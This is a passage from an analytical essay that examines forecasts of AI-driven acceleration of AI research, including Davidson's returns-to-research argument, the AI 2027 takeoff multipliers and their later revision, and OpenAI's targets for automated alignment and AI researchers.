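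Progress then accelerates only if better software raises the AI workforce's productivity faster than ideas get harder to find. Davidson illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes three papers in three months and so doubles its own running efficiency, which lets the same chips run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies write them in two months, and progress speeds up even though ideas got harder to find. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down.

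If the pattern of three and then four papers continued, each doubling would take two-thirds as long as the one before it, and infinitely many doublings would fit into nine months. That can't happen, but it shows how abrupt the model's behavior becomes once the loop is strong enough. With eight papers, each doubling takes a third longer than the last, and the first three take about a year.

The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice the effort of the previous one. Eth and Davidson therefore look for evidence that software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. They measure software progress in areas such as image recognition, where the computing power needed to run the best algorithms at a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, a doubling of efficiency about every 15 months. They measure effort by the number of human researchers in the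 field. By the image recognition figures, r is above 1 if research effort grew by less than about 74% a year.

They find that software progress probably outpaced effort across the areas they examined, and conclude that automated AI research could plausibly accelerate. In 2023, Davidson had found a much closer result on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, where the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. He called the data "super noisy" and warned that image recognition might be a poor guide to the algorithms of far more capable AI.

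Counting only people as research effort probably makes the feedback loop look stronger than it is. Between 2022 and 2025, the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If algorithms improved threefold a year, counting only staff gives an r between 1 and 1.6. But the companies' experiment compute was also growing, and some of the progress came from that.

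With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could run more experiments only if experiments got cheaper. Suppose that experiments stay at the same price, that labour has a weight of a half, and that doubling software doubles the AI workforce. The feedback loop is then half as strong, so r has to exceed 2 for a software explosion. If better algorithms also make experiments cheaper at the same rate, both inputs grow together and r only has to exceed 1. Much of the disagreement about a software explosion is about whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper.

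Eth and Davidson expect experiments to need less compute, because algorithmic improvements have made them more efficient in the past. Davidson suggests that automated researchers could also waste fewer experiments by finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear, and spending weeks studying results that people now skim. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools for an existing model, need almost no experiments. Even so, Davidson considers limited compute for experiments the strongest objection to his scenario.

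Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed AI researchers and reports in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* that most of them named the running time of experiments as the main limit on faster progress. One said that his field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so a lot of extra thinking wouldn't bring enormous speed-ups. In 2026 METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of experiment compute would block progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

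Training a new model can take months, which is a separate obstacle. Davidson replies that a company with a 10,000-fold software gain could train for one month instead of three and still get a 3,333-fold gain, two months sooner. Shortening training works only when software is already improving very fast, so it can keep an explosion going but can't start one.

### Why the loop looked too weak in September 2026

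Cunningham and colleagues, economists led by a METR researcher, tried to measure how close the loop was to sustaining itself. In their basic model, existing algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI a more capable researcher.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the strength of the loop. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the company adds no staff and no chips. The economists rearrange this condition as

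r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1, for the reasons above, and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The economists assume that making algorithms more efficient raises the index as much as increasing compute by the same proportion. Raising the index by one point therefore requires algorithms about 15% more efficient, which take about 15% more research effort when r is 1. So the loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's models, are one point apart.

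There is little evidence on that last quantity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which over 16 points is 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback loop seemed to be getting stronger.

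Reasonable changes to the inputs move this result in both directions. The fourfold uplift is to labour, so if labour has a weight of a half, research effort only doubled, which makes 4% a point instead of 9%. But one of the estimates the economists cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which 9% would exceed.

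The average since February 2025 may also understate the recent effect. Anthropic staff using the newest internal model reported twice the uplift they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. If research effort doubled, the loop passes 15% as long as the new model scores less than about five points higher. If labour has a weight of a half, that limit falls to about two and a half points. But METR cautioned, according to Infobae, that a gain for one employee isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

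AI can double the pace of progress at Anthropic even if the loop can't sustain itself, since the doubling comes on top of growth from hiring people and buying chips. The model's condition for a self-sustaining loop is much stricter, because it requires progress to accelerate with staff and chips held constant. For the same reason, automating all of AI research wouldn't be enough to set off an explosion if ideas got harder to find too quickly.

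The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the economists' 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

The calibration leaves out several effects. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and this would strengthen the loop over a longer period. Uneven progress would weaken it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves one part of model development but not another. If two processes each use half of a company's computing power and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the computing power needed for the same work falls by only about half.

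They also point to a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress flattened after a few thousand dollars per attempt, much sooner than human researchers' progress did.

### Measuring algorithms against a moving reference

All these formulas use a rate of algorithmic progress, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rate depends on which old algorithm serves as the reference. Researchers measure a new algorithm's efficiency by how much less computing power it needs to match the old one. If it always needs half as much, the gain is a factor of two at any scale, but if its advantage grows with the size of the training run, no single factor describes the gain.

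To look for such cases, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and removed one innovation at a time. Most innovations helped a little, and equally at every scale. But the advantage of Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, over LSTMs, an older kind, grew with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing power as Transformers to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold.

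The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the choice of reference. The paper describes a hypothetical series of models that all use the same modern design, a Transformer in which only some parts of the network process each word. The models differ only in that each is trained with more computing power than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the series shows algorithmic progress of about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but compared with an ordinary Transformer it shows none, because the modern design is twice as efficient at every scale.

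The problem also affects Cotra's chain through s, the share of progress that comes from algorithms. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues report, and algorithms improve by 63%, that share is only about a quarter. Doubling the overall pace then takes a progress multiplier of about 5 and, if labour has a weight of a half, a labour uplift of about 24. If algorithmic progress is zero, no multiplier can raise the overall pace. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up avoids this problem because it comes mainly from benchmark scores, but converting it into a progress multiplier or a labour uplift introduces the problem.

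The 63% and the zero come from an artificial example, and the real rate is certainly not zero. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, while an earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold. Better data or many small innovations might explain the rest. They also extrapolated a long way from small models and left out later advances such as reasoning models. But they attribute 88% of the gain they can explain, measured in doublings, to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. If that is also true of future algorithms, software progress would slow at a company that stopped adding computing power.

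A software explosion could stall for lack of compute. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, so better algorithms help without limit. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the available compute, and capability then stays flat until the company buys more chips. They offer a reason to doubt this alternative. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because growing compute made those worth finding. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

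## The research multipliers in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an April 2025 story in which AI systems take over research at a fictional company called OpenBrain during 2027. It forecasts a software explosion by estimating how long people would take to reach each stage without AI, then shortening that time to account for the speed-up AI would bring. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which relies more on the returns to research, places Kokotajlo and Lifland's result towards the aggressive end.

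The forecast has four milestones and starts in March 2027, when OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any of its staff. It assumes that training compute does not increase after that.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
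| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The human-only time is how long OpenBrain's researchers would need to reach the next milestone if they couldn't use AI, hire anyone or get more computing power. AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the four years in the top row don't apply. It describes the million years in the bottom row as probably too high, but allows that software progress could slow dramatically if computing power never grows.

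### What each milestone requires

To have a superhuman coder, OpenBrain must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, so an agent could meet it by making fewer false starts, without thinking 30 times faster. In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 coders as good as its best, each working at 30 times human speed.

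This AI writes, runs and monitors experiments, but people still decide which ones are worth running. AI 2027 uses "research taste" to mean the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from their results. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same two conditions for the whole job, including research taste.

The last two milestones are defined by how far the AI surpasses the best human. For a superintelligent AI researcher, the gap between the AI and the best researcher at a company must be twice the gap between that researcher and the median one, counted in doublings. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median, the AI has to be nine times as good as the best. Artificial superintelligence has to meet this standard in every cognitive task, compared with a whole profession instead of one company's staff.

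AI 2027 measures the multipliers against the workforce OpenBrain would have had if past hiring trends had continued. If the baseline were the company's actual staff, the multiplier would jump each time the company laid people off.

### The multipliers in the story

In the *AI 2027* story, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress in early 2026 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. By January 2027 the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace, and its successor, Agent-2, can triple it. In March 2027 Agent-3, the superhuman coder, brings the multiplier to 4. An unsigned summary attached to a forum copy of *AI 2027* gives a multiplier of 10 by mid-2027. *When Decades Become Days*, a Second Thoughts blog post that examines the scenario's assumptions, gives 2,500 for superintelligence, which the story reaches in December 2027.

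The story gives multipliers of 4 and 2,500 where the takeoff forecast gives 5 and 2,000. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but conducted earlier that year, Lifland explained how such differences could arise. The team wrote the forecast late in the project, and changing the pace of the story would have taken a lot of work. He says the forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly explained the team's reasoning, so the story's numbers are not the output of a model.

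A footnote equates the fourfold speedup in algorithmic progress with roughly twice the old rate of overall progress. If algorithms supply half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, the overall rate is 2.5 times the old one.

A multiplier compares progress with what people could do from the same starting point, so progress can still stop even when the multiplier is high. AI Futures Project illustrates this by supposing that the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 has been halving every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if people working alone would have run out of improvements after five to ten halvings, AI would run out too, after 18 to 37 days.

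The story's multiplier reaches 1,000,000 in 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they put little effort into that number because a plateau at 1,000 would leave the plot much the same. They suggest reading the number as a mixture, in which AI is 1,000 times as fast in some areas and in others makes discoveries that people would never have made.

### Why a hundredfold gain in coding becomes fivefold

AI 2027 guesses that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100 times. The definition of a superhuman coder accounts for a factor of 30, and the rest comes from having more copies, all as good as the best human coder. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because experiments still take time and people still have to discuss the results and choose what to do next.

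If coding took a fixed share f of the work and nothing else changed, research would go faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/100)

For this to equal 5, coding would have to be about 81% of the work. If coding were half of the work, research would go only twice as fast. Second Thoughts doubts that the share is that high, because it found in an earlier report that software engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code.

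Kokotajlo and Lifland reach 5 differently. They assume that a company with almost unlimited coding capacity would reorganise its research to need less of everything else, and they guess the size of each gain.

| Effect of very cheap coding | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Moving computing power to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less computing power | 1.2 to 2 |
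| Designing more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots, because all the coders are copies | 0.8 to 1 |

The top row is the least obvious. A company today might give its best team 20% of its chips. Giving that team all of them would make it perhaps 1.5 times as fast, since the chips would sit idle while the team wrote the code for its next experiment. When code takes almost no time to write, the team can use all the chips continuously and work about five times as fast. The company still has the same number of chips, so its gain comes from doing its best work first and using the results of each experiment to design the next.

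The other gains save computing power or get more out of it, much like the savings Davidson expects from automated researchers. People often waste computing power by leaving medium-sized experiments running overnight with nobody watching.

Multiplying the five ranges gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and AI 2027 rounds the 5.8 down to 5. The interval is only right if the errors in the five guesses are independent, but someone who is too hopeful about smaller experiments is probably too hopeful about wasting less as well. The result would be 1.9 if all five were at the bottom of their ranges and 18 if all were at the top. No survey or experiment supports the individual ranges, and AI 2027 calls the result "just a guess".

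### Where the 25 comes from

AI 2027 tries three methods for estimating the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier. The first extends the list above with further effects, such as better taste from having many more minds on each decision (a factor of 2 to 8) and from each mind being better (1.5 to 5). The product is 417, which AI 2027 discards because it "feels too high". It also admits that this counts against the coder's multiplier of 5, which came from the same method.

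The second method reaches its estimate in steps, partly from surveys. If every researcher at OpenBrain worked 30 times as fast, each would have only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. To estimate the effect, the authors informally polled six AI safety researchers on how fast they would work with a tenth of their current computing power. The median answer was 60% of their present speed, and the range was from 20% to no slowdown. The authors lowered the median to 40% because people at the leading AI companies probably depend more on computing power.

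They then extrapolated from ten times less compute to 30 times less, and concluded that research would run at 22% of full speed. Thirty times 22% is about 7. Their formula, 0.4 raised to the power log 30 / log 10, actually gives 26%, which makes the result nearly 8. The choice of survey answer matters far more. The poll's median of 60% would give 14, and its lowest answer of 20% would give less than 3.

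Next they multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, who could watch every experiment and think harder about each design. The 3 came from brainstorming. They then multiply by 2.5 because every AI is as good as the company's best researcher. The 2.5 comes from a second survey, done between November 2024 and March 2025, of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, against the 4 that the authors had expected. They assumed that the real workforce lies halfway between those two cases, so they took the square root of 6.25. Finally, they roughly halve the result because identical AIs share the same blind spots, and arrive at 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

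The third method uses answers that five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave to a similar question in March 2024, for an earlier report. They imagined 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, while computing power grew as usual. Their estimates of overall progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this mean to convert it into software progress and multiply by the same 2.5 for ability, which gives 24, with an interval of 5 to 112.

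Doubling the overall speed-up to get the multiplier is roughly right for large numbers but gives too high a result for small ones. If algorithms supply half of progress, an overall speed-up of 5 corresponds to a multiplier of 9, not 10, and a speed-up of 1.5 corresponds to a multiplier of 2, not 3.

AI 2027 settles on a multiplier of 25, and its authors were surprised that these two methods agreed. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. Without that factor, both would still find that 30 times the staff working at 30 times the speed makes research about 10 times faster, but that figure depends on the answers of six and five people, adjusted by the authors' judgement.

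The March 2024 survey also tested the practice of multiplying separate gains together. Respondents separately estimated the speed-up from debugging, smaller experiments and several other sources. Those estimates typically multiplied to about 14, nearly three times the total the same people gave when asked directly. If people overestimate in the same way whenever they break a speed-up into parts, the coder's multiplier could be closer to 2 than to 5.

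### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

Nobody has seen an AI researcher better than the best human, so AI 2027 extrapolates its later multipliers from the gap between median and the best human researchers. The eight survey respondents were also asked about research taste alone, and their median answer was that a company of the best researchers would be 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such gaps above the best human. Two gaps multiply speed by 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

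Superintelligence then needs roughly another 1.25 jumps of the same size, which would raise the research multiplier about 18-fold. AI 2027 reduces this to 8-fold to allow for expected diminishing returns, which gives a multiplier of 2,000.

The main question is whether taste can improve that far. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times as good as people at choosing experiments. They argue that the best researchers are much better than the merely good ones, with no sign of a ceiling near the top, and that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were exactly at the limit. This is a reasonable argument against a ceiling just above human level, but it gives little reason to put the ceiling at 1,000 times human ability rather than 5 times. They call their reasoning here "highly speculative".

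The estimates of how long humans alone would take are rougher still. AI 2027 bases its four years between coder and researcher on guesses about what an excellent coder might lack. It gives a 25% chance that the coder lacks a skill people could train in about two years with new exercises. It gives a 30% chance that the training would need much more computing power unless algorithms improved, and a 30% chance of a scientific gap such as learning from little data. Either of these last two would take about five years.

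The 19 years come from a formula. AI 2027 assumes that an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher would exist after about ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need five more years to build one as good as the best. Total effort would then have grown 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. The next milestone is twice as many doublings of effort away, so effort has to grow by 1.5 × 1.5, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years at the 2025 pace.

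The result is very sensitive to the five-year estimate. If that step took one year, the next would take 2.3 years, and if it took 25, the next would take almost 400. The forecast's interval of 2.3 to 380 years therefore comes from uncertainty about one earlier guess, which squaring magnifies. A similar rule gives about 80 years for the last gap with every input at its middle value, and 95 in the forecast's simulation.

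### Working out the calendar

The authors don't divide the human-only time by a single multiplier, because the multiplier grows as the AI improves. They let it rise geometrically, so that it grows by the same percentage with each step towards the next milestone. If H is the human-only time and the multiplier rises from a to b, the calendar time is

H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the first gap, H is 4 and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. This gives 4 × (0.2 − 0.04)/1.61, or 0.4 years.

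| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years by hand | Median in the authors' simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first simulated figure is lower than the one worked by hand because it includes the 15% chance of no gap. Added up by hand, 118 years of unaided research take about ten months, which is a compression claim with an average speed-up of almost 140 times. AI 2027's median for all the gaps together is longer, at about a year, because a few very slow simulations in each gap push up the total.

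The upper bound of the published interval for the middle gap, 0.04 to 56 years, seems to be a mistake. Calculated by hand, 380 human-only years come to about six calendar years. That is consistent with another part of the same forecast, where the 80% interval for this milestone ends in 2034.

The early work in each gap takes most of the calendar time, because the multiplier is still low. In the first gap, the first half of the work takes about 70% of the time. If the superhuman coder made research only twice as fast instead of five times, that gap would take almost nine months instead of five.

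The later multipliers affect the length of the takeoff less than their size suggests. Dividing 25, 250 and 2,000 by 2.5, which removes the survey answer about the best researchers, lengthens the takeoff from ten months to about 20. Changing the five-year guess to ten years has a larger effect. It raises the 19 years to 60 and the last gap to about 560 years, so the takeoff lasts a little over two years even if the first gap stays the same.

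The authors also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch for estimates. Four gave a median of 0.55 years for the first gap, and three gave one year for the second. The authors' own estimate was 0.3 years for each. The forecasters also expected a fast takeoff, but at roughly a third to half of the authors' pace.

### Objections and replies

Many critics have complained that the forecasts present intuition as modelling. A critic writing as titotal published the best-known attack of this kind. Lifland's discussion of it on AXRP is about the companion forecast of when the coder would arrive. He accepted some of the specific faults, and the team changed its model in response, but he rejected titotal's broader argument that such exercises have little value. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already pointed him to problems in the same forecast.

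The complaint applies at least as strongly to the takeoff forecast, because no one has measured anything above the human range, whereas the forecast of the coder's arrival could extrapolate a measured trend. Lifland said the greatest weakness of the takeoff method was that it is hard even to know how to ask people about human-only years. Kokotajlo supplied some of these numbers from his own ideas, and Lifland extended them to the later milestones. The authors say too little evidence exists for anything better. Writing the guesses down is still useful, because a reader who disagrees with the five years can replace that number and see how the forecast changes.

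Second Thoughts describes what the largest multiplier, making research 2,500 times as fast, would require. AI might choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that spoil half of them, and run each one with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these would be remarkable, and the scenario needs something like all of them together.

The blog also argues that automating 80% of an engineer's work wouldn't make AI research five times as fast, since progress also depends on chips and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection. They reply that the slowest task doesn't set a limit, because an AI that chooses experiments twice as well doubles progress even if everything else takes as long as before. This is a good answer for the superhuman researcher, but it doesn't help the superhuman coder much. People still choose the experiments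 at that stage, and its multiplier of 5 depends on how far extra coding can make up for scarce chips.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the story's co-author Scott Alexander, responds more generally to the worry that a limited supply of chips would hold back research. It argues that smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of all AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But the computing power available for experiments was also growing in those years, so this doesn't show what researchers could do with a fixed supply.

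Economists at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, are much less optimistic about a fixed supply. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, they think ideas get harder to find so quickly that a software explosion would improve efficiency less than tenfold. Epoch's model normally caps software at 10,000 times its present efficiency. Davidson counts three years of ordinary AI progress as a gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times, so on his scale the explosion would reach that cap after three or four years' worth of ordinary progress.

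Davidson is between the two camps. In work still forthcoming in April 2025, he gave a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of ordinary AI progress into one. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute their disagreement with him to how they each measure improvements in algorithms. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old one. They prefer to measure how much more the old algorithm would need to match the new one, which can be enormous. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who couldn't equal the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. In a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs likewise fell further behind the newer Transformers at harder targets. Davidson doubles his estimate of the returns to research to allow for this effect, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is too little.

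Second Thoughts also questions whether AI could become superhuman at everything without leaving the laboratory. Google's self-driving cars improved through years on real roads, where engineers discovered unforeseen problems, such as idle cars honking at each other all night in a San Francisco car park. In the forecast, AI masters business and biology within weeks, which leaves hardly any time to find such problems. Its authors estimate that general skill takes about half a jump beyond superhuman AI research, because they expect most of the ability to carry over. They offer no data for this, and delays in the outside world would damage this part of the forecast most.

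The blog also warns that surprises usually delay complicated projects. The forecast's intervals allow for long delays, but its median takeoff of about a year still requires several uncertain steps to each go roughly as planned.

### What the later model changed

In December 2025 the team replaced its forecasts with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old forecasts did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. It also renames the progress multiplier "AI R&D uplift", though the term still refers to a speed-up of software progress, not a labour uplift.

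Part of the change corrected an error. Lifland explains in AXRP that the old model of the coder's arrival treated a multiplier of 2 as doubling software's growth rate for as long as it lasted. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that software efficiency grows threefold a year and that it takes proportionally more research effort to keep improving it, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Without AI, efficiency grows 27-fold in three years. If AI doubles research effort throughout, the old method gives 729-fold growth, while allowing for ideas getting harder to find gives about 53-fold.

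The takeoff forecast didn't contain this error. Its human-only years and its multipliers both start from the same milestone, so they describe the same stock of remaining ideas. Lifland points out that this is why the authors could divide the years by the multipliers.

The team also found that it had overestimated the multipliers for the period between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. The old method assumed that an AI halfway to that milestone, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would have half of the speed-up, measured in doublings. With a multiplier of 5 at the milestone, an AI halfway there would already have a multiplier above 2. The new model gives smaller speed-ups before the milestone, partly because the old calculation had a bug. It also counts experiment compute as an input to research, while the old model of the coder's arrival counted only labour.

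The new coding milestone, the "automated coder", is easier to reach than the old "superhuman coder". It only has to replace the company's human coders at their normal speed and number, whereas the old one required 30 times the speed and 30 times the number. The multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder therefore can't be applied to the automated coder.

The largest conceptual change is that the model separates coding from research taste. The supply of chips limits how much better coding can speed up research. Lifland recalled in the interview that the model gives a multiplier of about 15 even with infinite coding labour, although the team is very unsure of this number. Gains from better taste have no such limit until taste approaches the best possible, because an AI that chooses experiments five times as valuable gets five times as much from the same chips.

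A fast takeoff now depends mostly on a loop in which better software produces AI with better research taste, and that AI finds further improvements in software. The loop accelerates if M is greater than β. M is how many tenfold gains in research effort come from the better taste that accompanies each tenfold gain in software efficiency. β is how many tenfold increases in accumulated research each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires.

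With Lifland's middle values, about 0.25 for M and 0.32 for β, each doubling of the multiplier takes about 20% longer than the last if only taste is improving. In the old takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The team is still very uncertain. The doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*.

The new estimate differs mainly in how quickly AI improves at research taste. The old forecast derived this rate indirectly from the authors' guesses about how many years progress would take with only human researchers. The new model combines data on how fast AI has passed through the human range in other skills with survey answers about how much researchers differ. Skills such as games or exams may be a poor guide to research taste, but they provide evidence beyond the authors' own guesses.

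In the model, computing power now keeps growing after coding is automated, so AI can still reach superintelligence when taste alone wouldn't be enough. Lifland told AXRP that his median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with about a one-in-five chance of more than ten. The old forecast was about one year, counted from a more demanding starting point.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the new model on different grounds, for depending on time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete). One setting controls whether each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note favours using rough estimates of how much AI helps researchers instead.

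Lifland largely agreed in the interview. He called the shape of the time-horizon curve one of the biggest limitations of the approach, and had hoped that a later version could rely on measured uplift. But measuring uplift had become harder too, because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI for a controlled comparison.

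## The goals and thresholds developers have set themselves

AI developers also publish numbers that they chose themselves, not ones derived from a survey or economic model. Some are a company's target dates for building an AI that does research. Others are rates of progress at which a company has promised to take precautions or stop.

### Superalignment's four years

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team. The company thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

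The Superalignment team planned to build what OpenAI called a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems step by step. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) adds that this AI researcher had to be trustworthy, because it would do the rest of the work.

This goal includes a date but no speed-up figure. OpenAI didn't say how much work was left or when the AI researcher would be ready, so a reader has to guess both to calculate the speed-up. If the problem would have taken people ten years and the AI researcher had arrived after three, the remaining seven years of work would have had to fit into the one year left before the deadline.

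The promise of computing power was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a fifth of only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, that amount would be just over 1% of it by mid-2027.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, less than a year after the launch, and OpenAI dissolved the team and dropped its four-year goal. Leike wrote at the time that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. The team hadn't built the automated researcher, so its history is little evidence of how much such a system could speed up alignment work.

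### An intern in 2026 and a researcher in 2028

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information described the same dates as a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By September 2026 the company was calling them goals. Calling an outcome plausible is a weaker commitment than calling it a goal, since someone might call a 30% chance plausible.

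OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) described the intern in nearly the same way six months earlier, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have written the definition to fit the result.

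OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", but its post sets no pass mark, such as a success rate on tasks of a given length. The post does report that, over six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks are well short of a few days of work. Because the definition includes the words "under human direction", an AI that needs regular correction can still meet it.

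An intern that meets the definition might speed up AI research only slightly. If well-defined tasks take up 40% of researchers' time and the intern does all of them without supervision, the researchers would finish a 40-hour week's work in 24 hours, a labour uplift of about 1.7. Using Cotra's weights, and assuming algorithms account for half of overall progress, algorithmic progress would be 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 15% faster. OpenAI expects the overall pace to rise by less than its figures for agent use.

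The computing power needed to run the intern could reduce even this gain. AI Productivity, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI planned to run the intern on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. If that is right, the intern would use chips that could otherwise go to the experiments it was supposed to help with.

OpenAI defines the 2028 researcher more loosely, as a system that can work under human supervision to advance both AI and alignment. Fortune (2026) adds that the system could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Heaven describes it as many agents working together, and quotes Pachocki's phrase "a whole research lab in a data center". That resembles Amodei's country of geniuses, but Amodei also estimated how much faster science would go, and OpenAI's research goals include no such estimate.

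OpenAI still plans to have AI do alignment research, although the Superalignment team, which first proposed this, no longer exists. According to OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the first of the company's three main goals is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on the alignment problem and keep people involved as AI improves itself. The 2023 plan was for a system that did alignment research, while the newer one is for a general AI researcher that OpenAI expects to be useful for alignment too. The newer plan's target date is eight months after Superalignment's deadline.

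A system that works only on alignment speeds up safety research without speeding up capabilities. A general AI researcher speeds up both, so it can shorten the early window that alignment work depends on. If it makes alignment research four times as fast and capabilities progress twice as fast, alignment researchers get only twice as much done before the window closes. OpenAI acknowledges that it "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep pace.

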